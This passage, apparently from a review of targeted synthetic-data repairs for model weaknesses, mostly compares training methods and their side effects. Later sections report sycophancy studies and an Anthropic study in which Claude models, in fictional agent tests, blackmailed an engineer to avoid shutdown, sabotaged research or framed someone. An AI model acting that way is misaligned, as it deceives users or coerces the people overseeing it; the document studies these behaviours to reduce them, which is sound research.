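| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 7.37% | 7.37% |
| 300 | 15.0% | 24.4% | 7.14% | 7.30% |
| 1,500 | 9.9% | 22.4% | 6.93% | 7.05% |
| 6,300 | 7.1% | 17.9% | 6.59% | 6.38% |

The first 300 targeted samples reduce error on the rare reviews by ten points, and the next 1,200 reduce it by only five more. By 6,300 samples, ordinary data gives lower overall error, although targeted data still gives much lower error on the rare reviews.

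The best stopping point comes earlier. When two groups have the same constants, Rolf and colleagues' result for the lowest overall error becomes

n_A / n_B = (γ_A / γ_B)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ is each group's share of real use. In the example, the ratio is (0.02/0.98)^(2/3), or about 0.075. With 9,900 other reviews, the student should have about 740 rare ones, so after some 640 targeted samples the next one would do more good elsewhere. The rare reviews would then make up 7% of the training data, well above their 2% share of use. Anyone who cares more about the blind spot than about the average should go further.

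In practice, nobody knows the constants. Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to five real datasets. Doubling a group's data cut the first term by about 30% in an image task, but by 5% or less in predicting ratings from book reviews. They warn that quite different constants can fit the same results. When they used small pilot samples to plan a new set of 20,000 book reviews, the recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost nothing to 14% across samples.

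It may be easier to watch for diminishing returns during the repair. *LiBaGS* (Moturu and Goldenberg, 2026) describes a method that selects synthetic samples until the estimated value of adding more becomes too low.

### Three comparisons in language models

Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, targeted regions where training examples were sparse, instead of measured failures. They used the student model's own representations to place maths problems on a map, then looked for squares with few problems in them. The student was less accurate in sparse regions, with a correlation of 0.81 between density and accuracy.

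The method takes two problems from opposite sides of each sparse square and averages their representations. The student turns the average back into rough text, and the teacher, Mistral-Large, writes a proper problem from that text and the two originals. For the untargeted set, Mistral-Large wrote one new problem from each randomly chosen original.

The students were Mistral 7B and two Granite models with 8 billion parameters each. Across two maths tests and training sets of 500, 1,000 and 4,500 samples, targeted data beat random data in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its average lead shrank from 7.4 points with 500 samples to 2.2 with 4,500. Much of the lead at 500 samples comes from Mistral 7B on GSM8K, which scored 62.0% with targeted data and 35.4% with random data. Its score before training was also exactly 35.4%, so the run with random data may have failed. Without that comparison, the average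 lead at 500 samples falls to 3.5 points.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting, because the teacher combined two problems for one set and imitated a single problem for the other. Combining problems may produce better training data however the problems are chosen. Combining random pairs of problems with the same instructions would have tested this. Jayaraman and colleagues also report no repeated runs.

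Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner but very small test with EvalTree. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 questions with answers for each set. Each question in the targeted set addressed one of the weaknesses that EvalTree had found, nine in maths and five in programming. For the untargeted set, GPT-4o mini received a general description of the whole subject. The training settings were the same, and each result is an average over five runs.

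Targeted data raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 48.70% to 52.42% on competition maths, and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B from 29.20% to 36.90% on data-science programming. The maths gain was 2.5 times the gain from untargeted data based on a general description, which implies that the untargeted data added about 1.5 points and targeting added another 2.2. The targeted set also did slightly better than the same number of randomly drawn real questions answered by the same teacher model.

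The variety of the questions is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Nine descriptions may produce more varied questions than one, but two other ways of finding weaknesses supplied just as many descriptions and led to smaller gains. A set based on nine randomly chosen abilities would have settled whether variety was responsible. The result also depends on how the regions are drawn. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, the programming score was only 33.36%, though the maths score rose slightly to 52.88%.

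The third comparison used far more data. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (STAT), He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model, GPT-4o mini, read a student model's attempts at about 500 difficult maths problems and identify the skills missing from each. One version, STAT-Sel, picks existing training problems that need those skills. The other, STAT-Syn, has the teacher write new ones.

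In one example, the student model handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but made a mistake solving the final equation. A method that looks for similar problems produced another ellipse question, while STAT produced an equation to solve.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH competition problems. Each method used about 9,500 pairs of questions and answers.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
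|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Existing problems, chosen at random | 27.8% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Existing problems similar to the failures | 27.4% | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Existing problems on missing skills (STAT-Sel) | 32.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| New problems similar to the failures | 28.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| New problems on missing skills (STAT-Syn) | 34.5% | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The best evidence for targeting is STAT-Sel's lead of 4.6, 6.3 and 1.8 points over random selection. Both sets came from the same pool of problems and solutions, so the teacher's knowledge can't explain the difference. STAT-Sel's data was more concentrated, with about 4,000 distinct problems compared with 7,500. But the set chosen by similarity was equally concentrated and did little better than random selection. The choice of target therefore seems to matter, at least for the two Llama models.

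The evidence for writing new targeted problems is weaker. STAT-Syn beat STAT-Sel for two students and lost for the third, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right skills. The experiments did not include a set of new problems on randomly chosen skills. According to an appendix, the stronger GPT-4o wrote STAT's new problems, so the two synthetic sets may have had different teachers.

Some of the leads may also be luck. He et al. report no repeated training runs, and they chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on MATH, the same benchmark they used to compare the methods. Qwen's lead of 1.8 points is small enough for this to matter. The diagnoses were also rough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with only 43% of the missing skills that GPT-4o mini named, so if the gains are real, a diagnosis doesn't have to be very precise to be useful.

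Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, compared data written in advance with data guided by the student's current state. On four maths and logic datasets with four small models, the guided data worked better, both at equal numbers of samples and at equal amounts of teacher computation. Simple rules for choosing what to generate, which take little computation, tended to beat methods designed specially for language models. An elaborate diagnosis of the student may therefore not be worth the extra computation.

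### Adding patients from a subgroup

Adding real data from a group can make a model worse for that group, although this never happens in Rolf and colleagues' formula. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied models that make predictions about intensive-care patients. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or only those from one ethnic group. The added patient records were real, not synthetic.

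Choosing data for a subgroup did not reliably help that subgroup. Neither a larger share of patients from a group nor a larger number of them predicted an improvement in the group's accuracy. Choosing patients who resembled those in the target hospital was also unreliable. For Black patients, adding data from the best of the other hospitals raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, while data from the median hospital raised it by 0.6 and data from the worst lowered it by 4.1. In a second dataset, even adding more patients from the same emergency department lowered accuracy for Black patients by one point.

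Changes in accuracy followed changes in mean discrepancy, Tan and colleagues' term for the gap between a model's average prediction and the true average. The link is partly arithmetic, since a large gap rules out high accuracy. If 10% of a group die but the model predicts death for 25%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. Still, the result is a useful warning about synthetic samples that mostly share one label.

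These results are noisy. Each hospital's test set had 400 patients, so a group making up 7% of them had about 28, and one patient changed the group's accuracy by 3.6 points. An ethnic group is also not a blind spot, because the model need not make the same kind of error on its members. The study is therefore better evidence against choosing data by group membership than against choosing it by diagnosed errors.

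### Choosing between targeted and broad data

Targeting makes the most sense when a region is rare in the training data and the student does badly there. In the worked example, a few hundred targeted samples nearly quadrupled the number of rare reviews the student trained on, while the same number of ordinary samples hardly changed it. The shrinking lead in Jayaraman and colleagues' results fits this pattern, though their comparison has other problems.

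The failure also has to be one that more examples can fix. Solving equations is a general skill that a small model can improve through training, which may be why STAT worked. If the labels contradict one another, as they did in the Quora questions, extra samples don't reduce the lowest achievable error. False labels are especially harmful in a targeted set because there may be few correct examples of the same kind to outweigh them.

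Broad data is the better choice when the region already has plenty of examples or when the student's errors are spread evenly. Dobhal and Singh recommend checking, before training, how much of the error lies between clusters and how much within them. Favouring some clusters over others gains little if every cluster contains a similar share of errors. Broad data is also safer when nobody can check the diagnosis or the labels.

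When the choice is unclear, it seems sensible to train one copy of the student on a few hundred targeted samples and another on the same number of ordinary ones before paying for a large set. The comparison is informative only if the two copies differ by more than repeated runs of the same training do.

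## How far repairs reach beyond the targeted cases

Whether targeted data beats ordinary data can depend on the test. A student model trained on sentences like "With this cast it should have been a triumph" may recognize the criticism in new sentences of that kind but still miss other indirect criticism. The result of a repair is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how much the test examples differed from the training examples.

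### Six kinds of test

The table runs roughly from the nearest test to the farthest. The examples continue the repair of the film-review classifier.

| Test material | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same items | "With this cast it should have been a triumph", once more | The training had no effect |
| New items from the same region | "Better jokes could have saved it" | The student memorised single sentences |
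| A region described by a different hypothesis | "My neighbour slept soundly to the end" | The student learned only one pattern |
| An independently built benchmark | Reviews that other researchers collected and labelled | The result depends on the teacher's own idea of the problem |
| A different form of interaction | A long conversation about the reviews, if the student can chat | The result depends on the format of the samples |
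| A different model trained by the same recipe | A second classifier, repaired in the same way | The recipe works only because of a quirk in one student |

The order is approximate because an outside benchmark can closely resemble the training samples, and a test on a different model checks the recipe rather than the repaired student.

Many of the studies described so far used tests near the top of the table, close to the cases they targeted. SwS retested its students on failed problems that were still in the training data, though it also used published maths benchmarks. *Targeted Data Generation*, LLM2LLM, and Qi and Wang used new items of the same kind. So did Lippmann and colleagues, who attacked new texts with the same program and tested their planted blind spots on reviews from the same dataset. A3 went further, using reserved hypotheses and outside benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues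 tested their agents' repairs on hidden benchmarks, open-ended audits and larger models. A3's sycophancy repair and the agents' deception repair looked weaker on the more distant tests.

### Training on a few failures to find their cause

Training a model on a few of its failure cases can help explain why it fails. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) started with models that did well on an ordinary test but badly on a challenge set, a test built to expose one weakness. They trained each model a little further on some of the challenge examples, then ran both tests again on unseen items. In later trial repairs, He and colleagues measured much the same two things, the gain on a cluster and the loss elsewhere.

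| Outcome | Challenge test | Original test | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked such examples |
| The gap stays | Stays the same | Stays the same | This kind of model struggles to learn the pattern |
| The original test suffers | May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps in their labels or shortcuts |

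Most of the experiments used two small neural networks that judged whether one sentence implies another. The gap closed for challenge sets that added a pointless phrase, such as "and true is true", to the second sentence. One network closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. But the repair may be very narrow, because learning to ignore a stock phrase does not necessarily help with other sentences that mislead the model in the same way.

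Misspelled words gave the second outcome. Neither network improved much, and neither did a version that processed individual letters, so unfamiliar words were not the only problem. A gap that remains after training is only suggestive, because more challenge examples might have closed it. Liu and colleagues also stopped training when results on the original data stopped improving, which may have been too early for the challenge data.

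The third outcome occurred with a challenge set about numbers. One network closed the entire gap with 100 examples and the other with 750, but both became much less accurate on the original test. They had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules are enough to score over 80% on this set. For example, 35% of its items contain "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those have the label "neutral". If the networks had been tested only on new items of the same kind, the repair would have looked completely successful.

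The same thing happened with questions about passages with an added misleading sentence. After training on 400 examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original test fell by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could learn to ignore the end of the passage. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the third outcome again in RoBERTa, a stronger model. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples about tables of facts improved its results on other altered examples but worsened them on the original tests.

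As with He and colleagues' clusters, the results are uninformative when nearly all the examples share one label.

### Questions written to fool a model

Two large experiments from 2021 tested whether human-written failure cases make better training data than ordinary examples. Their models are now old, but few later studies of repair have been as careful.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model. Everyone wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage and marked the answers. Some workers saw a model's answers as they wrote and earned 15 cents for each question it got wrong, on top of 75 cents for the set. The others worked without a model.

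The researchers then built training sets with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions workers had written while trying to fool it, and a third contained ordinary questions. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference, calculated from the paper's scores. The adversarial tests came from an earlier study in which people wrote questions to fool three models.

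| Training questions (about 11,300) | BERT: three adversarial tests | BERT: 12 outside datasets | RoBERTa: three adversarial tests | RoBERTa: 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 33.2% | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Written to fool BERT | 19.5% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Only those that did fool BERT | 16.9% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa a lot on adversarial tests. But on the 12 outside datasets, both RoBERTa and BERT did better on average when trained on ordinary questions. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it.

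Training on the questions that had actually fooled BERT gave the worst results on outside datasets. One likely reason is that those questions rarely asked about dates. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to avoid them. Only 50 of 1,130 questions that fooled the model began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary ones. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because they tend to collect among apparent failures and Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. The main exception was DROP, an outside dataset that requires arithmetic, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. People had also written DROP to fool a model, so it is closer to the adversarial tests than the other eleven outside datasets are.

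Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round of writing was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they ran 20 rounds, in which workers wrote statements that followed or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs, also without a model.

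Ordinary data was ahead after the first four rounds. After 20, the retrained model's data had produced the best student, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the student trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The retrained model's data had fewer usable examples, 6,911 compared with 7,684, and each cost about twice as much. It also worked for a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with it and 83.1% with ordinary data.

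Retraining the model between rounds probably helped because writers could not keep exploiting the same weakness. Their statements became more varied and grammatically more complex. But data written to fool a model that was never retrained also beat ordinary data in the end, so part of the benefit came from trying to fool a model at all.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because their tests were at different distances from the training data. Wallace and colleagues tested new statements about the paragraphs they had trained on. On two outside datasets, all three ways of collecting data gave about the same accuracy as the model had before this training. So 20 rounds of adversarial writing improved the model on ten paragraphs but had no visible effect beyond them.

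The models' starting points may explain why adversarial data did harm in one study but merely failed to help on distant data in the other. Wallace and colleagues started with a model that had already learned the task from three large datasets, while Kaushik and colleagues, in their main comparison, taught models the task with the new questions alone. Training BERT on the questions that fooled it left a deficit of 9.8 points on the outside datasets, which shrank to 6.1 when Kaushik and colleagues mixed in 23,100 general examples.

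### One template against sycophancy

A repair can also aim to teach a general rule instead of targeting one kind of question. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion of it, and they used a single template for all the training prompts.

In each prompt, a user gives a name and an age, says they are a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, and agrees or disagrees with a claim. The claims came from 17 public datasets. One claim is that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user's opinion was random and the correct response depended only on the claim, so the student could not succeed by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user. Wei and colleagues also removed every claim that the student got wrong when the prompt contained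 no opinion. Training on claims that the student can't identify as true or false can't teach it that the truth is independent of the user's view, and may teach it to answer at random.

The repair was tested on four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. One test used obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the repair, the models rejected these sums when the prompt contained no opinion but tended to accept them when a professor of mathematics endorsed them. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them with or without the endorsement. The smallest accepted all of them, perhaps because it could not tell apart the true and false claims in its training data.

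The training data contained no mathematics, so the repair did extend beyond the targeted subjects. But the test prompts closely followed the training template, including the professor's introduction. On questions of opinion, which have no correct answer, the repaired models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 points less often. The improvements were again largest on prompts that resembled the template, and smaller on philosophy and politics, where the prompts resembled it less.

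The right response to the sums was always to disagree, so the results also do not show whether the repaired models would still agree with a user who was right. Wei and colleagues did not test this, having found that the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without an opinion in the prompt.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tried this kind of data on three 7-billion-parameter models in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. The first three rows of the table give accuracy on questions from a separate sycophancy benchmark.

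| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading opinion | 48.9% | 48.4% | 56.7% |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, after the repair | 20.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Correct suggestions accepted after the repair | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |

The repair recovered 22% to 39% of the accuracy lost to the misleading opinions. In the test for the last row, the models first answered wrongly, and the user then tentatively offered the right answer. The repaired models mostly rejected these corrections, whereas unrepaired models that were only told to think step by step accepted 61% to 75% of them.

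The repair also did not carry over to a related form of pressure, in which the user says a correct answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure. The repaired Llama 2 kept the right answer 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the unrepaired model in the paper's main results.

Beigi and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to get the best results from Wei and colleagues' data. They also say the data promotes disagreement with incorrect prompts, although the user in the original template is right about half the time. If they changed that balance, it could explain why the students rejected so many valid corrections. Even so, partial success on a new benchmark and none on a new kind of pressure is roughly what one would expect from training on a single template.

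Sycophancy may also be too broad a target for any one repair. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with users and praising them as separate behaviours in a model. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measured social sycophancy, such as protecting a user's self-image when they ask for personal advice, and models that rarely agreed with false claims could still score badly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed selected weights from Llama 3.1 8B to reduce sycophancy. This is not a data repair, but it faces the same problem of transfer to other cases. One average score for social sycophancy fell only from 93.7 to 92.7, and the average for flattering feedback on users' work rose from 49.4 to 49.9.

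Wei and colleagues' template also misses much of the problem because it ends at the model's first reply. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in longer conversations, and they failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. Of the failures that its graders cited, 94% came after the first reply.

Consistency training, which resembles the agents' best deception repair, has given more encouraging results. The student answers a question without a misleading cue, then is trained to give the same response when the cue is present. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others held out of training. The repair therefore reached regions described by different hypotheses, although the biases may have had more in common with one another than with the pressure of a long conversation.

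In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. The repaired models resisted wrong suggestions more often on MMLU questions, which were not in the training data, and were no less accurate on the same questions without the suggestions. Unlike Wei and colleagues' method, this one needs no correct labels and can train on questions that the model gets wrong. However, the sycophancy test used the same kind of cue as the training, a user who suggests a wrong answer.

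### Training on reasons instead of similar scenarios

In most of the methods described so far, the teacher receives an explanation of the failure and uses it to write samples. The samples themselves can also include reasons, so that the student learns why one response is better than another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this.

In fictional scenarios, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main tests gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

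| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, where the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, where it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

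The researchers gave Claude extra instructions so that its answers would contain more ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. Both smaller sets used the same kind of scenarios, so the drop from 15% to 3% must have come mainly from the answers. Results were similar when each set had 8,000 conversations.

The advice data was much less like the tests. A user faced the dilemma instead of the model, and the model only had to talk, without using tools or taking actions. Training on this data still matched the result of training on a test-like set 28 times its size.

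The difference mattered more on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the results, while the model trained on advice did best. The models trained on these scenarios apparently included the one trained on 85 million tokens, whose data already contained ethical reasoning. If so, adding reasons to a narrow set of scenarios was not enough to make the repair generalise.

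The strongest alternative explanation is that the advice data had better answers. Claude had rewritten each answer after reviewing it against part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, training on the advice data left the harmful rate at 19%, hardly better than no repair, so the data's distance from the tests had little effect by itself. The rewriting may have worked by adding principles to the answers, but it could also have improved their judgement, detail or tone.

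Kutasov and colleagues do not report rewriting the test-like answers in the same way, so the comparison changes both the scenarios and how Claude wrote the answers. Applying the same rewriting to both sets would show whether the choice of scenario matters. Comparing equally good answers with and without explanations would isolate the effect of the explanations. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

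Evidence from finished models also suggests that repairs may not extend far beyond the targeted cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This evidence is weaker because the two models also differed in many other ways.

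Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents instead of conversations. Texts about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked, so the result is not clear evidence that teaching particular principles helps.

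A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme found that models followed their intended values better in unfamiliar situations when they were trained on texts explaining those values before being trained on specific behaviours. The Decoder described the study in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this approach in new settings and found that training on explanatory documents helped models generalise to behaviours that the later fine-tuning did not cover. The effect was weaker when the training data described a behaviour but contained no direct examples of it. Explanations therefore seem to work more reliably when added to demonstrations than when used in place of them.

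## What repairs cost elsewhere and how the damage is limited

Retraining changes weights that a student model uses for many kinds of input, so a repair can make the model wrong on inputs it used to get right. He and colleagues' *Interference in Context* measures this loss but doesn't explain it. Khani and Ribeiro (2023) explain it in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, using a model small enough to solve by hand.

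### How a new example changes distant predictions

The model's prediction is a weighted sum of three numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The numbers might be counts of three phrases in a film review, and the prediction might be the review's score. When there are fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Ribeiro assume that the model ends up with whichever of these sets has the smallest sum of squares, which is the set the usual training method finds for a model like this if the weights start at zero.

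Suppose the only training example is the input [1, 1, 0] with a score of 2. Fitting it requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and does not constrain w₃. The smallest weights that fit are [1, 1, 0], so the model predicts 0 for the input [0, 0, 1]. Suppose this prediction is correct.

Now add a second example, [0, 1, 1], also with a score of 2. It requires w₂ + w₃ = 2. If w₂ = t, then w₁ and w₃ must both be 2 − t, and the sum of squares is

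t² + 2(2 − t)².

This is smallest when 2t − 4(2 − t) = 0, which gives t = 4/3. The new weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. They fit both examples, but the prediction for [0, 0, 1] has risen from 0 to 2/3. The first example could not prevent this because its third number is zero, so it puts no limit on w₃.

Training on the damaged point, [0, 0, 1], with a score of 0 fixes the problem. It forces w₃ to 0, so w₂ must be 2 and w₁ must be 0.

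| Training examples | Weights | Prediction for [1, 1, 0] | Prediction for [0, 1, 1] | Prediction for [0, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] → 2 | [1, 1, 0] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus [0, 1, 1] → 2 | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The same, plus [0, 0, 1] → 0 | [0, 2, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three examples are enough to determine three weights. Nobody can write enough examples to determine the billions of weights in a language model, but a repair doesn't need to determine them all. For linear models, Khani and Ribeiro prove that the number of extra labels never exceeds the number of directions in which the other data can disturb what the model had learned. A language model isn't linear, so the proof is little help in estimating how many labels a real repair needs. But it is a reason to look for damage wherever the old and new models disagree.

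### CoDev: labelling the disagreements

Khani and Ribeiro built a method called CoDev on this idea. Several people each teach a classifier one concept, meaning a group of inputs and a rule for handling them. One such rule is that naming someone's religion doesn't make a sentence positive or negative. For each concept, CoDev repeats a loop:

1. A person supplies a few labelled examples.
2. A small local model trains on those examples alone, while the full model trains on them together with all the earlier data.
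3. GPT-3 writes new examples, taking as its starting points those on which the two models disagree most.
4. The person discards any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
5. Both models train on the new labels. The loop ends when a round adds no new examples.

The local model learns a simple rule from very little data, and examples from elsewhere can't distort it. When it disagrees with the full model, at least one of them is wrong, so each label the person gives corrects at least one model. In a small trial, the full model wrongly called "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, and the local model called "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, which the user also considered a mistake. Both models can make the same mistake, so CoDev occasionally shows the person examples on which the models agree.

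After each new concept, CoDev compares the full model with the local models for all earlier concepts and collects more labels if new disagreements have appeared. It also limits damage on the original data with a form of replay, retraining on the original examples where the old and new full models differ most instead of on a random sample.

Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier debugging tool in which GPT-3 also proposes examples for a person to label. AdaTest has no local models and doesn't check whether one repair undoes another. The student, RoBERTa-large, had to recognise duplicate questions. One concept was that "a positive person" means the same as "a person who is not negative". Another was that adding a word can change a question, as "accredited" does in "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" These concepts can easily interfere, because the first teaches the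 student to ignore some differences in wording and the second teaches it to notice them.

To measure the interference, Khani and Ribeiro trained one model on the first concept and another on both. They labelled 50 new sentences on which the two models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, learning the second concept broke 24 answers and fixed 2. With CoDev's data, it broke 7 and fixed 5. For a second pair of concepts, AdaTest's data broke 18 and fixed 18, while CoDev's broke 9 and fixed 20.

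These counts cover only sentences on which the models disagreed, and the study doesn't report how common such sentences were, so they are not error rates. Many of the sentences were unusable because they were invalid, off the subject or unclear. For the first pair, only 12 of CoDev's 50 sentences were usable, compared with 26 of AdaTest's. The second concept had caused errors on 7 of CoDev's 12 (58%) and 24 of AdaTest's 26 (92%), a smaller relative gap than between the raw counts. CoDev also started from AdaTest's data and added to it, so some of its advantage may come from having more examples.

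Another test started CoDev with ten misleading examples. The concept covered product reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin", but in those examples every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. A more accurate classifier then supplied 50 further labels in place of a person.

| | Reviews with the same bias | All battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.7% | 82.6% |
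| 50 more reviews with the same bias | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Training on more of the same data led the student model to associate batteries with praise and skin with complaints. In a test limited to reviews like the starting examples, this model would have looked better than CoDev's. The comparison favors CoDev, though, because the other method never received a positive skin review or a negative battery review. Fifty reviews drawn at random from the whole concept would have been a stronger baseline.

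GPT-3's ability to write varied examples may matter more than the search for disagreements. When CoDev instead chose real sentences from a fixed collection, it barely beat the usual practice of labelling the sentences for which the student model's predictions were least certain, with an average accuracy of 91.9% against 91.6% on one task.

### Penalties on change

CoDev needs someone to label the damaged cases. Penalties on change need no new labels, because they use the unrepaired student as the reference. The training loss becomes

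total loss = loss on the new data + λ · penalty,

where λ sets how strongly training resists change.

One such penalty, Learning without Forgetting, limits changes in the student's outputs. A frozen copy of the unrepaired student and the student in training both assign probabilities to the same options k. If the copy's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the penalty is

T² · KL(p ∥ q), with KL(p ∥ q) = Σ p(k) · log [p(k) / q(k)].

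The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the copy gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. Before comparing the probabilities, the method divides the scores that produce them by T, often 2, so that unlikely options count for more.

Elastic Weight Consolidation instead limits changes in the weights:

penalty = (1/P) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

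P is the number of weights being trained, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value before the repair. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, an estimate of how much the student's predictions on a set of reference inputs depend on it. If two weights with importances of 10 and 0.1 move by the same amount, the first adds 100 times as much to the penalty.

In the linear example, applying Learning without Forgetting to [0, 0, 1] would push the prediction back towards 0 without needing a label. But it would push towards the old prediction even if that prediction were wrong, so penalizing changes in outputs can also preserve mistakes.

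*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared several penalties in a search model that finds skills for AI agents. Skills are short written procedures for particular jobs, and the search model had to find the right ones among 34,396. The researchers trained it mostly on tasks written by a language model, but did not aim these tasks at the search model's failures. The study therefore shows what synthetic data can do to a model in general, not what a targeted repair does.

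The table shows recall, the share of the right skills that appear in the first ten results. The aggressive training used LoRA on many of the student's matrices. The gentle training used smaller LoRA matrices in fewer places and a quarter of the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. It also penalized changes in how the student represents each skill.

| | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 21 real tasks | 10 other real tasks |
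|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
| Aggressive training | 0.577 | 0.507 | 0.650 |
| Gentle training with a penalty | 0.608 | 0.540 | 0.850 |
| Gentle training without a penalty | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.850 |

The aggressive training improved results on synthetic tasks but cut recall from 0.850 to 0.650 on one of the real tests. That test has only ten tasks, and the whole drop comes from three of them. The paper's significance test shows losses on six tasks and an average fall of 0.40, so it seems to be based on a different and worse run. Six larger public search datasets provide better evidence. Aggressive training lowered recall on all six, in one case from 0.476 to 0.365, while the models with penalties stayed within about 0.011 of the original on every dataset.

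The penalties that Murtaza and colleagues recommend seem to have been unnecessary, judging by the last row of the table. Gentle training preserved recall just as well without a penalty, and all four penalties gave nearly the same results. The size of the LoRA matrices had some effect, but the learning rate and the choice of matrices probably had more, because recall on the ten tasks averaged 0.817 after gentle training and 0.683 after aggressive training with LoRA matrices of the same larger size.

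### Learning rates, and the case for reinforcement learning

Training settings also complicate the larger debate over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning caused far more forgetting. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on a larger model's answers to exam questions, it gained 11.1 points on such questions but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

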